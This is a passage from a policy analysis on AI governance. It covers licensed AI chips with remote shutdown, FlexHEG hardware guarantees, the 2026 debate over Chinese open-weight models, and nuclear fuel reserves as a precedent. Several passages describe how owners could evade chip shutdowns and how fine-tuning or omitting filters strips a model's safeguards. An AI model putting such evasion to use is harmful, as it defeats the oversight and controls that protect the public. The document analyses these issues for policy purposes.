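The chip also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back.

An owner could block a remote shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the internet. That would not work for long with a licensed chip, which stops when its current licence runs out unless it receives a new one. However, the authority has to wait until then for the chip to stop.

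The table shows how long this takes if expiry dates are spread evenly and every owner renews on the last day.

| Length of licence | Average wait before a chip stops | Chips stopped after 3 days | Chips stopped after 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 43% | 100% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 10% | 63% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 3% | 21% |

The Fable shutdown took effect within hours and lasted 19 days. If it had depended on 90-day chip licences expiring, nearly four fifths of the chips would have kept running throughout. Long licences are therefore little use in an emergency, but short ones make accidents worse. If the authority's computers failed for three days, 43% of chips on weekly licences would stop, compared with 3% on 90-day licences. Gomes suggests restricting a chip's abilities after a missed check-in instead of stopping it at once, which would reduce the harm from an accident.

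### FlexHEG and the limits of hardware control

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) is a more ambitious design. It would put a second processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check and enforce agreed rules. For example, it could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than a set amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes reports that the designers want the system to be open to inspection and secure even against governments, but accept that early versions may have to trade some security for more sophisticated rules.

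The owner, one government or a group of states could update the rules. A group might reassure a country like China more than a company's denial would, depending on how the group votes. If five states can issue licences and any one of them can renew a chip's licence, the chip stops only when all five refuse. Requiring all five to agree would instead let any one of them stop the chip. China would also have to trust that its chips matched the published design, and Gomes notes that frontier chips come essentially from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC.

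Hardware can more easily limit how much computing someone does than what they use it for, because the same calculations can help a defender fix a software flaw or an attacker exploit it. Attestation could show that a chip is running an approved model with its safeguards intact. This would be useful because, as Gomes notes, training on a few dozen examples can remove an open-weight model's safeguards in minutes. But a rule requiring approved models would bind only the chips that enforce it, and anyone with an ordinary copy of the weights could run the model on other hardware.

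Gomes also proposes tying the most capable models to approved chips so that nobody can run unauthorised copies. Developers would have to release the weights in a locked form that only those chips could open. Users could then no longer run the model wherever they liked, which is much of the reason for choosing an open-weight model. Existing secure processors are also too slow for the largest models. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which ordinary AI chips were on average 12 times faster than the general-purpose processors that most secure systems use.

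A licensed chip would make a downloaded model revocable again, at least for users who need advanced hardware. Someone who had downloaded the model to avoid being cut off would then want an unlicensed chip. Gomes accepts that overly strict rules could push users towards hardware outside the system. Good chips are much harder to replace than models, so most users could not switch quickly, but a large country could fund its own chip industry. A scheme that covered only data-centre chips would not affect smaller models, because they run on consumer hardware.

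### Chips already sold

Even if every new chip needed a licence, the old ones would keep working for years. Engineers might be able to add some controls to them, but not the full FlexHEG system. Gomes argues that governing new chips would be enough to start with, and compares this to phasing out leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals.

Suppose the world has 100 units of unlicensed computing power, every new chip has a licence, and total computing power doubles each year. The unlicensed share falls to 50% after one year and 12.5% after three, but all 100 units remain unless old chips wear out. Those remaining chips matter most for cyberattacks, because a small group may need only a few of them. Buyers who fear a cut-off would also have a reason to keep old chips longer and pay more for them second-hand.

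The US government can already influence how chips are used abroad without an off-switch. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster report that its threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that were already providing more than that to Chinese or other restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

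BIS can't switch off the chips in those data centres, but it can stop their owners from buying more. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year to compete. It matters much less to someone who already has enough chips to run a downloaded model.

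## Nuclear fuel: supplier cut-offs and the guaranteed reserve

A nuclear power station has to keep buying fuel to run, much as a cloud company has to keep buying chips to stay competitive. Most reactors can't use natural uranium as fuel until it has been enriched, and in the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. The US government stopped taking new orders in 1974 and tightened its export terms in 1978. Some customers looked to other suppliers, and Argentina secretly built its own enrichment plant.

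Governments later set up two emergency stocks of enriched uranium, so that a country worried about a cut-off would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant. Suppliers kept the right to refuse a customer. No country is known to have drawn on either stock, or to have given up enrichment because of them.

### Why each new plant matters

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium, which contains between 2 and 5% uranium-235, while weapons need around 90%. The same kind of plant can produce both. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and fuel enriched to 4% has only 24, so a country that makes its own fuel has already removed most of the atoms it would need to remove to make weapons material.

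The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting checks, known as safeguards, to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Each new national enrichment plant gives the agency more to monitor, and a government that stops cooperating still has the plant. Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* quotes a 2007 British paper, which concluded that the world is safer with fewer enrichment plants and more multinational control over them.

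### The closed order book of 1974

By 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission had nearly sold out the capacity of its three enrichment plants. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that by 30 June the commission had signed contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of reactors and had requests for another 91,000. Even with changes to how they ran, the plants could fuel only about 320,000 megawatts.

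The commission suspended new contracts on 9 June. In August it offered standard contracts for all 15 pending American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign customers got contracts that depended on regulators approving the reuse of plutonium from spent fuel. President Nixon promised that the United States would supply them in any case, but the commission took no further long-term orders.

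The cause was a shortage, but how the commission allocated the remaining supply gave customers another reason to doubt it. It had promised foreign buyers equal treatment, which they understood as first come, first served. But during the freeze it signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them fuel, and it later moved five contracts from Japan to European countries. GAO warned that the uncertainty might encourage foreign suppliers, and that the United States could then lose its influence over other countries' nuclear policies.

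The closure lasted almost four years, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), and foreign suppliers established themselves in that time. The two main European suppliers were under way before it began. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970, and the French-led consortium Eurodif dated from 1973. In March 1974, three months before the closure, the commission's Brussels office reported little European interest in American contracts, partly because these projects were taking shape. The commission had also begun to require customers to sign eight years before their first delivery, and European utilities wanted to stay free to buy from the new plants.

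European utilities then changed their minds. By the end of June they had submitted 33 requests, after the oil crisis had enlarged their nuclear plans and Urenco's schedule had started to slip. They were hedging, and the closure limited how much they could buy from the United States. The closure probably brought customers to Urenco and Eurodif sooner.

The American share of the market has since shrunk greatly. Power Magazine reports that the United States now imports roughly two-thirds of its enrichment services and that Russia has an estimated 40 to 45% of world capacity. Another likely reason for the decline is that the American plants used gaseous diffusion, while Urenco used centrifuges, which GAO says need about 5% as much electricity.

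### Brazil's deal with West Germany

Brazil had bought its first nuclear power station from the American company Westinghouse and expected American fuel for later ones. In August 1974 the commission announced that it could not guarantee that fuel. The contracts, signed two months earlier, allowed it to do this, but Brazil's military government was furious, especially because Egypt and Israel had kept their contracts. In 1975 Brazil agreed to a huge nuclear deal with West Germany that included enrichment technology.

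Patti and Spektor (2020), in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, conclude from American and Brazilian records that the announcement strengthened Brazil's search for other partners. It can't have started the search, because talks with West Germany had begun in February. Brazil already wanted to enrich uranium itself and had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. West Germany also had its own reasons to sell, including support for its nuclear industry and for the governing coalition, according to Bandarra (2021) in *From Bonn with love*.

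Changing suppliers did not free Brazil from American influence. Under pressure from Washington, West Germany withdrew its offer of centrifuges and offered an unproven enrichment method that seemed less useful for making bombs. It also told Washington that it would impose strict safeguards. Brazilian officials recognised that relying on West Germany alone would be as risky as relying on the United States.

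### The 1978 rules and Argentina's secret plant

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made American nuclear exports conditional on much wider inspections. From March 1980, a country without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those that used nothing American. The Act also committed the United States to maintaining enough enrichment capacity to supply foreign customers, in the hope that a reliable supply would make the new conditions easier to accept.

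GAO found in 1981 that this promise was a weak incentive. The world was heading for a surplus of enrichment, and the American plants were running at about 40% of capacity. Customers now worried about slow and unpredictable export licences, and about a yearly review that might tighten the rules again. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had reported that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive". Some foreign buyers said the policy had affected their choice of supplier, but GAO could not separate its effect from those of price and reactor type.

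In 1978, after Argentina refused full inspections, the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's five small research reactors. In November 1983 the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission announced that the country had secretly built and run a pilot enrichment plant. He called the project a legitimate reaction to the American decision. The plant was outside IAEA safeguards, and in *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) the CIA said it expected the plant to remain outside them.

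The CIA also noted that Argentina had for many years wanted a complete fuel industry free of inspections. Its two working power reactors ran on natural uranium, so it needed little enriched fuel. The cut-off gave Argentina a practical reason to enrich uranium and a respectable public justification, but its government might well have built the plant anyway.

Argentina's response weakened oversight much more than Europe's did. A utility that moved from an American supplier to Urenco reduced Washington's influence, but still bought from governments that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. Argentina apparently imported some components for its plant, but it ran the plant itself, without international inspections. A firm that switches from one hosted AI model to another is like the utility, while one that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is closer to Argentina.

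### The two reserves

Arms Control Today (2015) traces the idea of an international fuel bank to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The idea came back after 2003, when the exposure of a covert Iranian enrichment plant prompted about a dozen proposals. Two of those proposals led to physical stocks of low-enriched uranium.

| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Oskemen, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Siberia |
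| Opened | 2019 | 2010 |
| Size | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Owner | IAEA | Russia, until a delivery |
| Who paid | Donors, $150 million for 20 years | Russia; the uranium was worth about $250 million |
| Price to a user | The full cost of restocking | The market price |
| Who approves a delivery | IAEA director general | IAEA director general |

The IAEA bank began with a $50 million pledge from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The pledge depended on governments contributing another $100 million. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* lists $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. Kazakhstan, which hosts the bank, also contributed, according to The Times of Central Asia.

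The IAEA sets five conditions for drawing on its bank:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station.
2. The country cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
3. The IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material.
4. The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with safeguards there.
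5. The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will also cover the uranium it receives.

The country pays before delivery and may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel. It needs the IAEA's permission to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on. The director general decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed. This limits political interference but doesn't remove it, because the Board consists of governments and can disqualify a country by taking up a question about its safeguards.

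Angarsk has similar conditions and covers only non-commercial disruptions, so a country that fails to pay its supplier can't use it. Russia would ship the uranium to St Petersburg and transfer it to the IAEA, which would immediately pass it to the customer. The IAEA's director general decides whether a country gets the uranium, but it stays in Russia until the handover. A country that fears a cut-off by Russia would be safer relying on the bank in Kazakhstan.

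Both stocks are small. Harvey equates Angarsk's 120 tonnes with two full loads for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. If a reactor replaces a third of its fuel each year, that stock could supply one reactor for six years or six reactors for one year. The world has more than 400 reactors, so the reserves could help a few isolated customers but could not replace a major supplier.

They also hold uranium in a chemical form that a factory must turn into finished fuel. In December 2022 the United States suspended exports of fuel components for Koeberg, South Africa's nuclear power station. According to Daily Maverick's *A new look into why the US blocked exports of nuclear fuel* (2023), it did so because South Africa insisted on its right to make its own fuel in future. A delivery of uranium alone would not have replaced those components.

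### "Inalienable rights"

The IAEA's Board usually decides by consensus, but Russia had to ask for a vote on its Angarsk fuel bank proposal in November 2009. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009) gives the result as 23 in favour, 8 against and 3 abstentions. The eight votes against came from Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela.

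A diplomat told Horner that the countries withholding support feared the plan could "erode their Article 4 rights". Article 4 of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Earlier that year, the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mainly African, Asian and South American countries, had rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the grounds that it was sensitive. They suspected that a voluntary fuel guarantee would later be used to justify forbidding them to enrich uranium.

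Neither reserve requires a country to give up enrichment, and the Board's resolution on Angarsk states that it does not affect treaty rights. Harvey still thinks the critics were right that the sponsors wanted fewer national plants, knew they could not easily ban them, and hoped to make them unattractive. Brazil and Argentina had both been affected by American supply decisions in the 1970s, so they were unlikely to be impressed by a guarantee whose rules the supplying countries had largely shaped.

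### Did the reserves change anyone's decision?

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the plant that hosts the IAEA bank as saying that nobody had requested uranium since the bank opened. No delivery from the Angarsk reserve is publicly known either. This lack of use alone does not mean the reserves have failed, because they can, like insurance, reassure countries that never draw on them.

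It is harder to find a country that changed its plans because guaranteed fuel reserves reassured it. Argentina restarted work on its old enrichment plant after voting against Angarsk. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* quotes the country's president calling enrichment "a right that we should never have resigned". But Argentina had planned the restart since 2006, before Russia proposed the reserve, so the restart is weak evidence that the reserve failed to reassure it. Iran's safeguards violations would have barred it from using Angarsk, and Harvey doubted that Iran would scrap expensive, fortified plants for a promise of fuel.

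Most countries with nuclear power buy enrichment abroad, but they already did so before the reserves existed. An enrichment plant costs billions of dollars, which is hard to justify for one or two reactors, and competing suppliers already offer protection against a cut-off. World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* quotes the view that a refusal by every possible supplier was very unlikely, though the reserve might reassure countries that worried about it. The competing suppliers that weakened American influence after 1974 may therefore have done more than the reserves to keep other countries from enriching uranium themselves.

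The conditions also exclude the countries that most worry the sponsors. Brazil in 1974 and Argentina in 1978 had not accepted comprehensive safeguards, so neither could have drawn on a reserve with today's rules. A conditional guarantee is mainly useful to a customer who accepts oversight but fears losing supply over a dispute between others.

### A guarantee for AI users

Many of the foreign hospitals and companies that lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 were customers of that kind. The fuel reserves give them a useful precedent for the AI access guarantees that some people now propose. The conditions for drawing on a reserve are public, an outside body applies them, and the recipient stays under supervision. The original supplier can still refuse to sell, but the customer may still be able to get fuel from a reserve.

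The guarantor's job would be harder with AI. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so the IAEA has time to consider a request. Users can lose access to a hosted model within hours, so a guarantor would already need to have a copy of the weights and enough computers running to take over.

A country can also protect itself by storing fuel. Kazakhstan wants a uranium reserve that would meet the needs of its planned power stations for more than 100 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026). Customers can't store answers from a hosted model in the same way. They could store an open-weight model, but it would soon fall behind newer ones, whereas uranium from 2019 is as useful now as it was then.

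Reactors use up fuel, so a country that breaks its promises after a delivery will eventually need another delivery. A model isn't used up, so one copy could serve every eligible customer if the guarantor had enough hardware, but anyone who stole it could keep using and copying it indefinitely. The guarantor would therefore have to provide access to the model without handing over the weights, much as the IAEA would provide fuel without providing an enrichment plant.

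Fresh reactor fuel also cannot be used in a bomb as it stands. A country would have to enrich it further, or use it in a reactor and then extract the plutonium that forms there, and the IAEA's terms restrict both. An AI service, however, may be dangerous as supplied. If a government shuts down a model because attackers can misuse it, a guarantor that keeps the same model running would defeat the purpose of the order. The guarantor could safely offer only a substitute, such as the older Claude models that stayed available when Fable went offline.

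## The 2026 debate over restricting open-weight models

Governments set up the nuclear fuel reserves to make national enrichment plants less attractive. Another way to keep customers on a supervised system is to restrict the unsupervised alternative. In summer 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models but held back. Most of the measures it discussed would have affected companies that rent such a model from a cloud provider much more than people who run a copy on their own machines.

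### What Washington considered

The idea was about a year old. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had discussed four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply
- publishing an official warning about Chinese AI laboratories
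- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach
- writing rules against Chinese open models under the Commerce Department's powers over domestic supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched the best American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times account, reports that the options debated over the following weeks included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies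 doing business with the Chinese developers.

By the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese competitors on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions because they feared these would lock in the two companies' lead. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model. According to SmarterX, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open weights models". He wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and crack down on large-scale distillation.

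Each side had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Google rent out those chips. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

The administration backed off after the industry protested, and turned to making American models more competitive. A ban would also have taken cheap models away from American companies when there were few good domestic replacements, and China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington in September. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. These reasons are commercial and diplomatic, and the administration seems to have given little weight to whether a ban would bring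 users back to systems that somebody can monitor and withdraw.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still put no developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November it was considering a milder step, requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Disclosure would discourage use without a restriction that could anger industry or Beijing.

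### What the House chairs recommended

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairs think the models will be harder to trace, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

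Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their three case studies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The delivery company DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families.

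DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison with Huawei. The company said replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Chinese models may be as hard to find as the chairs fear, but they look much easier to replace than Huawei's equipment on thousands of radio masts.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The strictest would ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. Others would create an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other components inside a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. The bans would not apply to Airbnb's use of Qwen to answer its customers.

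The chairs also want the government to support American open-weight models through access to federal computing power and purchases by federal agencies. This could reduce dependence on China and the fear of hidden flaws in Chinese models. But if Airbnb replaced Qwen with an American open-weight model, nobody could recall that one either. The government would have more influence over an American developer before release, when it could ask for tests or a delay, but no more power over the copies afterwards.

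Companies that use Chinese open-weight models still depend on China for new versions. The chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

### What oversight a departing user leaves behind

How much oversight a user escapes depends on where the open model runs.

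| Arrangement | Who can monitor use | Who can repair the model | Who can stop the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Its developer or cloud partner | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| Open model, sold as a service by a US or European host | The host | The host, for its own customers | The host or its government, until the user finds another host |
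| Open model, installed by the user on rented machines | Mostly the user | The user | The host can close the account |
| Open model on the user's own machines | The user | The user | Nobody outside, short of seizing the machines |

Airbnb runs Qwen on the infrastructure of a US-based provider, so American authorities can still find that provider and give it orders. A move like Airbnb's means the model's developer is no longer involved, but the host still knows who is paying and can close the account. The host may supervise less strictly than Anthropic or OpenAI would, because several hosts can sell access to the same open model, and one that blocks too many requests may lose customers to another.

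The user of a private copy also controls its safeguards. Casper and colleagues explain that the filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so the user can leave them out. Further training can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Bot Mutiny reports the House finding that testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%, for an estimated $4,400.

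A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. This protection stays in every copy, at least until someone teaches the model what is missing. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which it did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering is even harder to use against cyberattacks, since defenders need much of the same knowledge.

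Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a company can also weaken a model's safeguards accidentally by training it further on harmless data. If many products use the same open model, they may all inherit the same flaw. Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models under the name Z.ai, helped write the framework. The framework recommends stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, because the developer can do little afterwards.

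### Where governments can still step in

According to the House report, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading download site over the previous year, so removing them there would inconvenience many people. Removal would not affect existing copies, sites in other countries, or modified versions under new names. Gomes notes that by 2025 the site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models.

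Cloud hosts are a better place to control the largest models, because few users own enough hardware to run them. The 2025 plan to make hosts liable for breaches would have applied to American hosts, but not to foreign hosts or private machines. It could also have moved some users beyond American supervision. If American companies stopped hosting Kimi K3, some of their customers would return to a closed American model, but others might use Moonshot's own service in China or run a private copy.

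Procurement rules govern what the government and its suppliers use. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order includes other companies' products built on DeepSeek but exempts national security systems. A supplier may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government. But the order doesn't cover purely private use, and it can be hard to tell what a product contains, as the Cursor case shows.

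Liability rules make the company that deploys a model pay for the harm it causes. Gomes points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to companies that deploy modified models. Liability can make a business with assets and insurance more careful, but not an anonymous criminal abroad. Licence terms have a similar weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese organisations used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

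The Entity List might achieve less than its supporters hope. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so they had no supplier to drop. Zhipu is already on the list, yet the American company Vercel was sending its customers' requests to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the supply of advanced chips.

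### A gap of about four months

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar estimate of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. In cyber skills, the gap is four to seven months. Özcan and colleagues quote a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so the gap has shrunk considerably.

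Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, estimates less precisely that Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind American ones. The House chairs argue that a six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which five months earlier Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

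A shutdown can achieve less when open models are only a few months behind closed ones. Suppose a new closed model has a dangerous skill, and open models will have it five months later. If the government shuts the closed model down two months after its launch, it can keep the skill from the public for three more months at most. That delay could still be very useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the model would find, but otherwise it only postpones the harm.

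A short gap also makes it easier to switch from closed models to open-weight ones, but on some tasks the gap is much larger than average. In one test that Mozilla reports, models had to find several facts in a very long text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm that searches thousands of pages at once would lose much more by switching than a company that sorts customer emails.

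### Does restriction push AI use out of sight?

Gomes expects that restriction without a supervised alternative will push AI use out of sight. But much of his evidence concerns things other than open models, including a case of chip smuggling and a workplace survey about forbidden chatbots.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, grew while Washington left open weights unrestricted, and so did the use of programs for running those models on home computers. This growth shows that a ban would be hard to enforce, but it gives little evidence of where people would go if there were one.

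The evasion of Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies is closer to what Gomes describes, although those customers stayed on a closed model.

Banning open models would also have a different effect from banning customers from a closed model, because it would remove the alternative that users might switch to. Companies such as Airbnb would probably obey, and many would return to a closed model, which would increase the share of AI use that somebody supervises. But the people a regulator most wants to watch would be the most likely to ignore the ban. Gomes doesn't estimate the size of either group.

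His argument is stronger for countries with little computing power of their own. He cites research that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. In other countries, a smaller downloaded model may be the only kind a hospital can run without a foreign supplier. If the United States discouraged its developers from releasing such models, the hospital could still use a Chinese one.

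Gomes also objects that restricting open weights would not fix a related weakness, since researchers have removed a closed OpenAI model's safeguards through the company's own customisation service. This is true, but OpenAI can monitor, change or close that service, while a developer has no such control over a model that people have downloaded.

### A model of who gets delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare the benefits and harms of releasing weights. A laboratory has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and it can:

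1. keep the model under controlled access, for example as a hosted service
2. give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
3. publish the weights at once with safeguards
4. publish them at once with minimal restrictions.

Three groups react to the choice of whether to restrict open-weight models. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal the weights, distil the model or find a substitute. Opportunistic misusers take whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including the many people who maintain software, often lack the adversaries' resources.

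In Commey's model, each group under controlled access waits a random time for an adequate substitute. A group that finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the weights would remove this wait. The figures below use Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The last row assumes that opportunists never find a substitute.

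| Group | Average wait | Chance of still having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic misusers | – | 100% |

On these assumptions, restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it delays opportunists most of all. The better policy depends on how much good the defenders would do and how much harm the other two groups would do. The model also includes a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

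In the simplest version, controlled access prevents a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with released weights, where λ is the rate at which they find a substitute and ρ is the discount rate. If they need five years on average to find one (λ = 0.2) and ρ is 10% a year, controlled access prevents a third of that harm. At Commey's baseline rate, it prevents about a tenth.

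Controlled access is therefore better than releasing the weights when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. If adversaries can find them quickly enough, release can become the better option. But if opportunists would do enough damage, or the irreversible losses are large enough, controlled access remains better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

In a more complicated version of the model, each of the four policies is best under some combination of assumptions. Commey tested 2,048 combinations in each of three ranges of assumptions, and how often each policy was best depended strongly on the range. A government therefore can't use the model to choose a policy, but can use it to identify what it would need to measure.

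The second policy resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic has not promised to publish the weights. The policy gives defenders a head start only if they install their fixes before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders need three months on average and the weights come out after six, a given defender has a 74% chance of finishing in time, assuming adversaries find a substitute at Commey's baseline rate. If adversaries need only five months on average, the chance falls to 60%.

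The model's assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently fits the current market badly. When Zhipu publishes a new GLM, adversaries, defenders and many opportunists can all download it the same day. If the wait for a substitute averages five months for every group, only 9% of each would still lack one after a year. Keeping an American model closed would then do less to hold back attackers, but also less harm to defenders.

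The model is about a laboratory that has not yet released its weights, so it applies more directly to the chairs' plan for new American open-weight models than to a ban on Chinese models that people have already downloaded.

### Who leaves?

The companies in the House report look like ordinary businesses, and a business that uses a model to summarise customer calls is unlikely to also use it to hack a bank. In a letter to DoorDash, the committee chairs recognised that companies choose Chinese models because they are capable, cost less and can be customised more (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

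If such companies are the ones that leave, protection falls much less than the regulator's coverage does. Suppose again that coverage falls from 90% to 60% of AI use. If the users who leave are a tenth as risky as those who stay, protection falls by about 5% rather than by a third. Most of that loss would come from accidents and unrepaired faults. For example, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company using such a model has to find and fix the problem itself.

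Determined misusers have good reason to avoid a supervised model whether or not governments order shutdowns, so a more restrained shutdown policy would not bring them back. The chairs describe breaches of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

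Opportunists are the hardest group to predict. Anthropic's 11.4 million account bans in six months suggest that many rule-breakers use a closed model, although some may have opened several accounts. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, which should keep many casual misusers away from them.

Ordinary companies could weaken that barrier by switching to open models. If enough of them paid for these models, hosts would have more reason to cut prices, and developers would make the models easier to install. A fraudster who would never have set up a large model could then rent one cheaply from a host that asks few questions. This indirect harm could matter more than the loss of oversight over the companies themselves, but nobody has measured it. People can download a model without becoming customers of its developer, so there is often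 no customer record of who has switched.

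## Proposals for a shutdown power that users would accept

Restricting open-weight models would keep users on supervised systems by taking away the alternative. Governments could instead make the supervised systems less risky to depend on. Since the Fable shutdown, think tanks, AI companies and allied governments have proposed limits on when and how Washington can switch a model off. It is hard to design limits that reassure customers without slowing the government down in a real emergency.

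### Rules written in advance

The government gave Anthropic its evidence verbally and published no standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the restricted models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

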